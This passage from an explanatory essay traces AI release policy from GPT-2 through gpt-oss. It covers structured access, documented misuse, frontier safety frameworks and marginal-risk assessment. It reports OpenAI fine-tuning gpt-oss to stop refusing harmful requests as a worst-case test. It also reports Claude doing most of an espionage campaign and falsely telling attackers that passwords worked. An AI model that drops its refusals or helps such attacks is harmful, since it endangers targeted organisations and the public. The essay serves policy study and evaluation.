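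OpenAI (2020) said that malicious use of GPT-2 was hard to prevent once the model was public, and that an API let it respond to misuse after release. OpenAI approved customers individually and reviewed each application before it went live, asking who would use it, how risky it was and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. It would cut off anyone who used GPT-3 for harassment, deception, radicalisation, spam or astroturfing. It was most wary of applications that let people generate large amounts of text on any subject, and preferred ones with a narrow topic, a limit on length or a person checking the output.

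This method required less foresight than publishing weights, because OpenAI could change the rules as it learned more, and it did. In 2021 its documentation still discouraged customers from building open-ended chatbots, but by the end of 2022 OpenAI offered its own, ChatGPT.

Under this arrangement, researchers could not examine the model itself. OpenAI set up an academic programme, received tens of thousands of applications and started with very few people. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) lists the fair allocation of access as an open question for the field, and *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) raises the concern that such programmes could entrench inequalities between institutions.

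An API also makes a model easier to misuse in one respect, because using it takes less technical skill. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), the Middlebury team that had fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing reported that GPT-3 needed only a suitable prompt to produce polemics in the style of a particular terrorist. They found that anyone with access to a hosted model could do this without technical knowledge. GPT-2 had been awkward to use, which kept out some unskilled people. With GPT-3, preventing misuse by such people depended almost entirely on OpenAI's ability to recognise them.

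### From central access licensing to structured access

The 2018 report had proposed a very similar arrangement under the name "central access licensing". *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) developed a general theory of such arrangements, using GPT-3 as an early example.

| | Central access licensing (2018) | GPT-3 (2020) | Structured access (2022) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the model runs | On the provider's servers | On OpenAI's servers | Preferably on servers, but possibly on users' machines |
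| Who can use it | Everyone who accepts the terms | Customers whom OpenAI approves | Depends on the user and the purpose |
| How the provider limits misuse | Terms of use, limits on speed | Review of applications, filters, monitoring | Controls in the model and in the procedures around it |
| What happens to offenders | Legal action | Loss of access | Loss of access; the provider can also withdraw a capability |
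| Changes to the model | Not discussed | Fine-tuning through the interface, if OpenAI allows it | Approved changes at arm's length |
| Who sets the rules | The provider | OpenAI | The developer, ideally under public or independent standards |

OpenAI restricted who could have access, whereas Brundage and colleagues had envisaged access for everyone. It also relied on closing accounts, which is faster than suing their owners.

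Shevlane argued that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which they can use without having a copy. In his view, people debating publication had therefore been wrong to frame the question as which information to share or conceal. He compared access to the tool with a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

Withholding some of the information does not prevent bad uses while allowing good ones, because the information needed for good uses is usually enough for bad ones too. In 2019 Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could produce no text without that code, but if they found a substitute online they could use the chatbot without restriction. Shevlane thought GPT-2's staged release had the same defect, because the smaller models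 were worse at everything, not just at writing fake news, and anyone could modify them. He therefore classed the release as selective disclosure rather than structured access.

Structured access requires two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use a system and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from removing the use controls or building a version without them. If a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests and then publishes the weights, a user can train it to stop refusing. Engineers had tried to protect models that run on users' own machines, for example by making a model so sensitive that any change to its weights ruins it, but Shevlane considered this difficult.

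He expected critics to accuse him of giving AI companies too much power. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, as they do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. He also argued that publishing a model does not necessarily spread power evenly. For example, the police benefit most when handcuffs become widely available, because they have the legal authority to use them, and an employee cannot use a surveillance program to monitor the boss.

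The second reply is right about surveillance but is weaker for language models, which a student or a small company can use about as well as a government office. The first reply depends on institutions that did not exist. Between 2020 and 2022, OpenAI alone decided who could use GPT-3, and customers it refused had no independent body to appeal to.

### Safety and revenue

OpenAI gave up the credit and goodwill that come with publishing when it withheld GPT-2, but it could also earn money by keeping GPT-3's weights private. Wired's *OpenAI’s Text Generator Is Going Commercial* (2020) summarized the new pitch as "Pay us to put it to work in your business." Hern (2020), in *Elon Musk-backed OpenAI to release text tool it called dangerous*, described the service as a rentable version of something OpenAI had once considered too dangerous to release. That was inaccurate, since GPT-3 was a new model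 and OpenAI had released GPT-2 in full seven months earlier, but the suspicion behind it was reasonable.

OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing an API. It listed revenue first, to pay for research, safety and policy work. The second reason was that GPT-3 was too expensive for most small companies to run themselves, and the third was control over misuse. A year earlier, in 2019, however, OpenAI had written in its announcement of an investment from Microsoft that building a product was the obvious way to cover its costs but "would mean changing our focus" (quoted in *Why the nonprofit OpenAI made GPT-3 a commercial product*).

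The criticism grew on 22 September 2020, when Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3 in a way that "democratizes AI technology". MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020) commented that OpenAI was supposed to benefit humanity and was now benefiting one of the richest companies in the world. OpenAI had already said in its own announcement that day that the licence was for Microsoft's products and services and would not affect access through the API. InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) also pointed out that OpenAI would keep offering the model.

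This assurance mattered to customers but did not answer the main criticism. An exclusive licence is worth much less if anyone can download the same model, so OpenAI now had a strong financial reason to keep the weights private, regardless of the risk of misuse. The 2018 report had warned against using safety as a cover for competitiveness. Partnership on AI acknowledged in 2021 that outsiders find it hard to tell real concern about consequences from a desire to protect valuable technology.

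OpenAI's later conduct suggests that revenue had become a sufficient reason by itself for not publishing GPT-3. OpenAI had justified releasing the full GPT-2 partly on the grounds that others had published comparable models, but it still did not publish GPT-3 after Meta released OPT-175B, a model of the same size, in 2022. This does not show that the concern about misuse was insincere. In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) cited both motives for the GPT-3 decision and pointed out that it had since published the weights of other models, such as the speech-recognition system Whisper.

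### Models that anyone could download

Some people responded to GPT-3 by building open alternatives. A year after deciding to withhold his copy of GPT-2, Connor Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a decentralised collective. It published the language models GPT-Neo and GPT-J, along with the Pile, the dataset used to train them. BigScience, a community of more than 1,000 researchers, built the multilingual model BLOOM in public. BigScience had over 30 working groups, on subjects from the choice of data to the carbon footprint.

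Unlike the graduates who copied GPT-2 to prove that it could not be contained, the members of these projects wanted researchers outside a few rich companies to be able to study and shape large models, which an API does not allow. But they gave up the means of control that OpenAI had kept. The Middlebury team had warned in 2020 that copies of GPT-3 without its filters would be cheap and efficient tools for extremists.

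A model of GPT-3's size took about two years to become downloadable, compared with 189 days for GPT-2. The main reason was probably cost rather than restraint, though DeepMind had trained an even larger language model, Gopher, and kept it closed.

Stability AI tried to combine the two approaches in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, which generates images from descriptions. The company first let people use the model on its servers and planned to publish the weights later. According to Solaiman, somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted version appeared. People who copied GPT-2 had to rebuild it, but the leak made that unnecessary for Stable Diffusion. A staged release therefore depends on the developer's security as well as on how hard the model is to replicate.

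*Democratising AI* (2023) also urges realism about partial restrictions. In one of its examples, Google Research published a technique for imitating an artist's style but withheld the code because malicious people might use the images to mislead viewers. A published description can be enough for a competent programmer to recreate the code.

### Solaiman's gradient

By 2023 developers had tried so many arrangements that "open" and "closed" no longer described them. Solaiman arranged them in six levels, according to how each developer first released its system:

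| Level | What outsiders can do | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully closed | Read what the developer chooses to publish | Gopher; Google's image generator Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Get more access over time | GPT-2; Stable Diffusion |
| Hosted | Enter requests and see the results | Midjourney; ChatGPT |
| API | Build the model into other programs, and sometimes fine-tune it | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the model, but without some parts, such as the training data | OPT-175B |
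| Fully open | Also examine the data and repeat the training | GPT-J; BLOOM |

Outsiders can audit systems lower in the table more thoroughly, but developers have less control over their misuse. Power is more concentrated towards the top of the table. Solaiman did not pick a best level, and thought every level needed safeguards and advice from people outside the developer's organisation.

Staged release is hard to place in this order because it is a schedule rather than a kind of access. Each GPT-2 model could be downloaded from the day OpenAI released it, while Stable Diffusion began as a hosted service. Ovadya and Whittlestone's distinction between what is released, when, and to whom describes both cases more precisely, though a single scale is easier to use.

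Some steps between the levels are also harder to reverse than others. A developer that moves a model from hosted access to an API, as OpenAI did with its image generator DALL·E 2 after seven months, can reverse that decision the next day, but it cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.

Solaiman found that most of the systems she tracked were fairly open until GPT-2, and that restrictions became more common afterwards. Language models with fewer than 6 billion parameters generally remained fairly open, while large companies kept their more powerful models closed or partly closed. Google and DeepMind most often released nothing, and OpenAI most often chose something between full release and none. GPT-2 may have set an example, but the timing alone doesn't prove it, because large models also became much more expensive to train and much more commercially valuable in the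 same years.

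## What misuse has occurred, compared with the forecasts

OpenAI could see what customers asked GPT-3 to do because the model ran on its own servers, but nobody could monitor GPT-2 that way once people had downloaded it. OpenAI published its first lessons about misuse in 2022 and began regular reports on banned accounts in 2024. These publications, along with evidence from other developers, researchers and governments, can be compared with the 2018 forecasts and with the four misuses OpenAI had feared from GPT-2: fake news, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing.

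The five-year period that Brundage and colleagues considered ended in February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT was released. Much of the best-documented misuse came after that period.

| Forecast | By February 2023 | By December 2026 | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personalised phishing and fraud | Experiments, machine-written spam | Organised scammers use AI | Right, mostly late |
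| AI-assisted hacking | Mostly experiments | Spies and extortionists use AI | Right, late |
| Imitated voices and faces | Many sexual deepfakes, a reported voice fraud | An established tool of fraud | Right, but underweighted the sexual images |
| Machine-written propaganda | Less prominent than OpenAI expected | Many campaigns, uneven audiences | Right about use, effect unproven |
| Cheaper state surveillance | In use in Xinjiang | Officials also try chatbots | Right, on time |
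| Autonomous drone attacks | People steered most drones | AI guides some drones in war | Partly right |

### What OpenAI saw in GPT-3's first two years

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), with Brundage as first author, reported that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had built its rules and monitoring mainly around risks researchers had predicted, such as misleading political content and malware written with Codex, its programming model. Customers also misused GPT-3 in ways OpenAI had not anticipated, or had not expected to be so common. The paper's two examples were spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

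The medical spam matches one of the fears of 2019. The role-play is harder to classify. It broke OpenAI's rules, but someone who acts out a racist fantasy alone with a chatbot is not obviously trying to harm anybody's security, which was the 2018 report's test for malicious use. A company's count of rule-breakers therefore includes more than the report set out to forecast.

OpenAI had also worried about long misleading articles like those human propagandists had written, so it limited how much GPT-3 could write at once. A pilot study then showed that the limit had little effect on how often customers broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts that make misleading material look popular might be a greater risk. The 2019 experiments on GPT-2 had mostly tested whether people believed news stories, so they had little bearing on this kind of misuse.

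"Hundreds of actors" is hard to interpret without knowing how many customers OpenAI had, how many it investigated and how many it missed. The company said it was looking for ways to share statistics on incidents, and asked what kinds of incidents it might still be failing to detect. It also admitted that it had acted slowly in some cases because it had no clear policy on them.

### Influence campaigns and their audiences

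OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) reported that the company had closed accounts linked to several covert campaigns, and that its services had not significantly increased the campaigns' audiences. One campaign, by the Israeli company Stoic, used AI to write articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook and X and to invent biographies for fake accounts. According to KQED, all the campaigns mixed AI-generated material with other content. Ben Nimmo, who investigated them for OpenAI, said AI helped the campaigns produce more content and translate it but did not solve their main problem, distribution.

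The 2018 report's argument about cheap labour applies much better to fraud than to propaganda. Suppose, for illustration, that a propagandist spends 30 per cent of the budget on writing and translation and 70 per cent on reaching an audience. If AI makes the writing and translation free, the same budget pays for about 43 per cent more campaigns, which is useful but hardly a transformation. In phishing, sending an email costs almost nothing, so nearly all the cost of a personalised message is labour.

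Later reports mostly support Nimmo. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted more than 40 networks it had disrupted since February 2024, including scammers, hackers and propagandists. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described accounts linked to the Russian network Rybar that translated and generated posts for Rybar's own channels. They also seem to have supplied posts to a wider set of X and Telegram accounts with no visible connection to Rybar. Some of this material was batches of short comments, as OpenAI had expected in 2022. All the scams and influence campaigns in that report used AI-generated content, but their results differed greatly, so something other than access to AI must explain much of the difference.

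Propagandists have also exploited the credibility of experts. In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts that promoted an Israel-based think tank, which used real researchers' names and misattributed academic work, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*. Two months earlier, OpenAI had described probably Chinese accounts that generated comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that debate, but the evidence that the accounts were deceptive may still be sound.

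AI's contribution is clearest in the two campaigns that OpenAI exposed in October 2026. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Russian operators used an invented identity to run a supposed research centre in Latin America. They recruited local people, who apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for, and this research made up much of what the centre published. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

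The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported more generally that campaigns that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. This complicates OpenAI's 2022 view that short posts might be the greater risk, because the choice of outlet probably matters more than the length of the text.

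ChatGPT was useful to both groups, but the people running the Russian accounts seem to have used it mostly to write reports for their superiors. According to those reports, one story drew a response from a member of the European Parliament, though the writers had a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI observed that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

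None of this measures persuasion. An outlet with 2 million followers may have few readers for a particular article, and those readers may ignore it. OpenAI also has an interest in finding that its product made little difference. A convincing test would compare similar campaigns with and without AI, and have outsiders measure their audiences. Brundage and colleagues were cautious on this point, noting that propaganda can be effective without AI. Their forecast of wider use has come true, but the evidence that AI has made propaganda more influential remains weak.

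### Imitation, fraud and sexual images

Brundage and colleagues anticipated AI-assisted fraud in 2018. Besides phishing and imitated voices, they imagined chatbots that win a victim's trust in long conversations and eventually appear as another person in a video call. They also expected criminals to use AI to estimate how much a victim could pay and to negotiate with ransomware victims.

Some of this happened within five years. In 2019 an insurer reported that thieves had imitated a chief executive's voice to take €220,000 from a British energy company, though the public account of that case depends on the insurer's statement. A better-documented case came in early 2024, a year after the five-year period ended, when an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video meeting with imitations of colleagues. This was very close to the 2018 scenario,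 and the imitation clearly mattered, since the employee had at first been suspicious of the request.

Such tools have since become easy to get. Many are free or cheap, need no technical skill and allow anonymous use, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The same report described criminals who imitate executives and relatives to get money, and noted researchers' concern that deepfakes could make evidence in court less reliable. "Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" had made a similar prediction in 2018 about the value of video as proof.

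Organised scammers also use ordinary chatbots. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) described networks probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria that used ChatGPT for scripts, translation and conversations with victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) described another Cambodian group, whose members posed as investment advisers, romantic partners and police officers and ran gambling schemes. This fits the 2018 prediction that attackers would no longer need to speak their victims' language. But the scam industry was large before it had chatbots, and a list of banned accounts does not show how much more money the scammers took because of AI.

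In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classified 96 per cent as non-consensual pornography. Brundage and colleagues had discussed fake videos mainly as a threat to trust in recorded evidence. They therefore missed much of the harm to the women whose faces appeared in them, because a video can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake.

### Phishing experiments

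The 2018 report's evidence on automated phishing came from a test on 90 Twitter users, but later experiments with better language models make its forecast much more convincing. In a 2023 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues, 30 to 44 per cent of recipients clicked links in emails written by GPT-4. For emails that people wrote using a set of expert rules, the figure was 69 to 79 per cent.

A year later Heiding's team automated the whole process, including research on each recipient, and tested it on 101 people:

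| Type of email | Recipients who clicked |
| --- | --- |
| Generic phishing | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Fully automated | 54% |
| Automated, with human corrections | 56% |

Each group had about 25 people, so the figure for automated emails has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way. The experiment therefore shows a large advantage over generic messages, but it cannot show that AI equals an expert. The economic argument for mass personalised phishing does not depend on that. As in 2016, a click was only the first step towards a theft.

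### Intrusions

For several years the public evidence of AI-assisted hacking was mainly experiments and attempts to write malicious software. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) reported that attackers were mostly adding AI to tools they already had. For example, Russian-speaking groups had tried to refine programs that steal passwords or take control of a victim's computer.

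Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported two more serious cases in 2025. In August it described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and threatened to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. In November it described an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Some security specialists complained that it had published too little evidence for outsiders to check this.

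Governments have reported cases too. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found malicious software that queried a language model while it ran, and linked the software, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military intelligence group. Anyone could download the model, so its developer could not have stopped the attack by closing an account.

The extortion case fits the 2018 report's central concern because one person carried out attacks that might previously have required a team. AI probably contributed more here than in the influence campaigns, because attackers lacked skilled labour. But its help was not always reliable. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes told the spies it had obtained passwords that did not work, or secrets that were in fact public.

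### Surveillance and repression

The forecast about authoritarian governments came true soonest. Six days after the 2018 report appeared, Human Rights Watch described a system in Xinjiang, in western China, that combined data from cameras, checkpoints and other sources and flagged people to the police as potential threats. Officials detained some of them. The system closely resembled the 2018 report's surveillance scenario, but it was already running, so the scenario partly described existing practice.

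Officials have since tried general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described users, apparently in China, who used or tried to use models from OpenAI and another American laboratory in connection with what looked like a surveillance operation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reported that someone associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and that ChatGPT refused. The same user had also asked it to edit status reports about covert operations against critics at home and abroad.

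OpenAI concluded from those reports that the wider effort was "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained". The resources involved suggest that suppressing dissent still takes many people. High spending does not refute the 2018 report's argument that AI would make repression cheaper, because a government may spend its savings on more repression.

### Drones

Cheap drones have transformed warfare since 2018, but AI accounts for only part of this. Brundage and colleagues had made this distinction, writing that the threat from robots carrying explosives "exists independently of AI" but that autonomy could magnify it.

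The war in Ukraine supports both halves of that statement. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. People steered most of these drones by video. The drones were effective because they were cheap and numerous, even though 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's video-guided attack drones failed to reach their targets.

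AI helps most when jamming cuts the link between the pilot and the drone. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised drones' success rate from 10 to 20 per cent to about 70 to 80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need nearly seven drones for each hit without the guidance and between one and two with it. The gain is large, but it builds on an industry that already produced drones in huge numbers.

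When the five-year deadline passed, the evidence of autonomy was much weaker. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones capable of attacking without a link to an operator, but it did not establish that any drone had chosen and killed a person by itself. Among non-state groups, Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on Israeli border posts in October 2023, which took cheap hardware rather than AI. Whether Ukraine's defence against an invasion counts as malicious use is also debatable, but it is relevant to the forecast because a terrorist could use the same equipment.

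### What the forecasts underweighted

The 2018 report contains little about biology, which later became central to decisions about releasing models. Brundage and colleagues treated biology mainly as a source of lessons about dual-use research, though they also cited a paper on using AI to plan chemical synthesis. Their list of physical attacks is limited to drones, vehicles, robots, rifles and swarms, and none of their scenarios involves using AI to make a biological weapon.

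The forecasts also largely overlooked how much a simple interface matters. Clark counted this among his mistakes in the 2024 essay that Willison quotes. He and his colleagues had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the technology, but few attackers had OpenAI's skills. Much of the disruptive use of AI grew only after products such as ChatGPT made the models easy for anyone to use.

Clark thought the most disruptive use of language models so far had been filling the internet with low-grade text to make money, a use OpenAI did not list in 2019. The people who do this mostly want advertising revenue and mean no harm, so it falls outside the 2018 report's subject. It is closer to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe called a structural risk.

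### What Clark and Brundage concluded

Clark wrote that all four misuses OpenAI had feared from GPT-2 occurred, but mostly much later and with far better models. He judged them less significant than OpenAI had expected, at least by mid-2024. He regretted that OpenAI had not run more experiments to support its warnings. It had compared machine-written news with real news, for example, but had done nothing similar for impersonation.

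Clark suspected that withholding GPT-2 had produced more copies of it, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. That was true of the two graduates who published OpenGPT-2, by their own account. It is less convincing for companies such as Nvidia, which had commercial reasons to build large models anyway. Clark's argument about cost is stronger. He put the price of training GPT-2 at about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 five years later, and concluded that nobody can control a technology that gets cheaper so quickly. He still supported one proposal from the original announcement, that governments should monitor the abilities and effects of AI systems.

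Brundage defended the decision more firmly. In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* cited GPT-2 as an example of treating a system with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. It linked this caution to a belief that very powerful AI would arrive in a sudden jump, and said the company now preferred to learn by releasing systems step by step. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, accused it of rewriting history. He wrote on X that no part of the GPT-2 release had rested on such a belief. He conceded that an immediate release would probably have been fine in hindsight, but said that did not make it responsible given what people knew at the time. He feared that OpenAI wanted to dismiss concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of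 imminent danger.

Clark and Brundage can both be right. Clark was mainly judging the forecast, which was wrong about timing and severity, while Brundage was judging a decision made under uncertainty. A precaution can be reasonable even if the harm never occurs, but it has to be proportionate to the risk, and OpenAI had published little evidence in 2019 about how large the risk was.

### Why low observed misuse is hard to interpret

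If observed misuse is lower than forecast, the danger may have been exaggerated, precautions may have worked, or much of the misuse may have gone unnoticed. If the danger was exaggerated, even models without safeguards should cause little harm. If precautions worked, unrestricted models should cause more harm than restricted ones of similar ability. If much of the misuse went unnoticed, outsiders should keep finding cases that developers missed.

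The public record of misuse is clearly incomplete. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian scammers it described in 2026 only after a lead from WhatsApp. The first known article by the invented Iranian journalists appeared in July 2025, 15 months before OpenAI exposed them. Both the Russian and the Iranian operators hid their locations with software that redirects internet traffic. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer leaves no record with the developer, so the public record overrepresents misuse of commercial chatbots.

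More reports do not necessarily mean more misuse. If a developer goes from finding 5 per cent of abusive networks to finding 10 per cent, its count doubles even if the number of networks stays the same. A change in the number of banned accounts is therefore weak evidence of a change in misuse unless the developer also reports how hard it looked.

Showing that precautions prevented misuse is just as difficult. ChatGPT refused to help with the campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user could have turned to another model or written the plan unaided. The people behind the suspected surveillance operation had already tried models from two companies. Refusals and bans probably hinder unskilled attackers most, and those attackers are also the most likely to give up.

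The most likely reason that no large-scale misuse of GPT-2 came to light is that its danger was exaggerated. From November 2019 anyone could download the full model and use it without restriction, so OpenAI's delay could not have prevented misuse after that. Some spam written with GPT-2 probably went unnoticed, but large-scale abuse would have been harder to miss.

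## Misuse as a test for releasing models, 2023–2026

OpenAI had no written rule for deciding when to release GPT-2. Its staff listed their worries, waited, gathered some evidence and made a fresh judgement at each stage. From 2023 the leading developers adopted policies that set out in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what precautions the developer would then take.

### Thresholds and safeguards

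Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework three months later. Both companies used capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could do serious damage if misused. Staff test each new model against the thresholds. If it reaches one, the company needs matching safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of users, and better protection of the weights against theft.

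The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model is High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, a High model could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model, and must also have them during development for a Critical model.

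OpenAI designed its Preparedness Framework for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This excludes most of what it had feared from GPT-2. The first version also covered persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category in 2025 and left political manipulation to its ordinary rules for users. Even a model that wrote perfect fake news would not cross any of the current thresholds. The narrower scope is defensible because OpenAI can't reverse an epidemic the way it can close a propagandist's account. However, the framework largely leaves out fraud and sexual deepfakes, which are among the best-documented misuses of AI so far.

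Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre that Allan Dafoe founded at the Future of Humanity Institute. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0, which has no such general commitment. It argued that a developer that stopped alone would leave the field to less careful ones (Anthropic 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company recommends for the whole industry from what it will do by itself. Anthropic must now publish regular risk reports, and outside reviewers examine some of them.

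| | GPT-2 in 2019 | OpenAI's current framework | Anthropic's current policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the developer measures | At first, informal impressions; later, readers' trust and the accuracy of detectors | Help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks; AI self-improvement | Help with known and new biological or chemical weapons; automated research; risks from misaligned models |
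| Who decides | OpenAI | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Anthropic's leadership, with outside review of some reports |
| What follows | Release the next size or wait | Safeguards before release, or during development | A published argument about the risk, and safeguards to support it |

The tests have improved, but in both companies the people who decide on a release still work for the company that wants to sell the model. Both policies also make allowances for competition. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Its reasoning was similar in November 2019, when other people's models had already made withholding GPT-2 less useful.

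Developers have usually acted before they had proof of danger. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent similarly two months later. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that after recent tests it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI was also uncertain about GPT-2 in 2019, but at that time nobody had written down what a developer should do in that case.

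Legislators have adopted parts of these policies. GovAI describes them as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but it lets them decide whether to release a model.

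### Marginal risk

Most of these safeguards fail once people can download the weights. A developer considering open weights therefore has to ask how much harm people could do with the model if it had no safeguards, and how much of that harm they could do without the model.

The usual way to approach the second question comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues defined marginal risk as the harm an open model adds beyond what attackers could already do with existing tools, including closed models and ordinary web searches. They proposed six steps for assessing it. The right-hand column of this table applies the steps to phishing:

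| Step | Question | Phishing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | Who would do what with the model? | Criminals send tailored emails to steal passwords |
| Existing risk | How common is this without open models? | Very common, and closed chatbots can already write the emails |
| Existing defences | What stops it now? | Spam filters, browser warnings, extra login checks |
| Marginal risk | How much harm would the open model add? | Little, if the defences look at senders and links rather than the writing |
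| Ease of defence | Could defenders cope with the addition? | Email companies could update their filters, but people change their habits slowly |
| Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | That criminals use the model only to write |

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues then reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including phishing, disinformation, voice cloning and biological weapons. They concluded that most of this research was not enough to establish the marginal risk. Studies had shown, for instance, that language models could provide dangerous biological information, but had not compared this with what a person could find on the internet. The evidence was stronger for sexual images made without the subject's consent, where open image generators had clearly made abuse easier.

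Their framework would have improved the debate over GPT-2. OpenAI and many of its critics disagreed about how much the model would add to existing abuse, but they did not measure the increase.

As with the staged release of GPT-2, small additions of risk can accumulate, because each open model becomes part of the baseline for the next. A capability threshold avoids this problem because it is a fixed level of ability. The two approaches can also conflict, since a model above the threshold may add no risk if an equally dangerous one is already public, while a model below it may add risk if it is the first of its kind that anyone can download.

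### gpt-oss

OpenAI used both approaches in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. It came in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The smaller had 13 times as many parameters as the model OpenAI had withheld in 2019.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues at the company tried to create the most dangerous version of it that an attacker could produce. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) calls their method malicious fine-tuning. They trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They let it search the web while it worked on biology problems, and had it practise hacking on exercises like those used in security competitions. The test was demanding because it assumed an attacker with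 OpenAI's own expertise and a lot of computing power.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below the High threshold in both areas. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what was available. OpenAI cited both comparisons in deciding to publish the weights, the first as evidence about the threshold and the second as evidence about marginal risk.

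OpenAI looked for the worst case with gpt-oss before publishing the weights, when it could still decide not to release them. This was a clear improvement on 2019, when it left this kind of test to the Middlebury team and published the first GPT-2 weights before it had the results.

"Worst case" is still too strong, because the test could show only the worst that one team achieved with the methods of mid-2025. Attackers can keep the weights for years and apply techniques invented after OpenAI made its decision. OpenAI also designed and graded the test itself, although outside experts reviewed the method. The test relied on answers to questions and simulated exercises, which may not indicate what people can do with a model in practice.

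### A laboratory trial with novices

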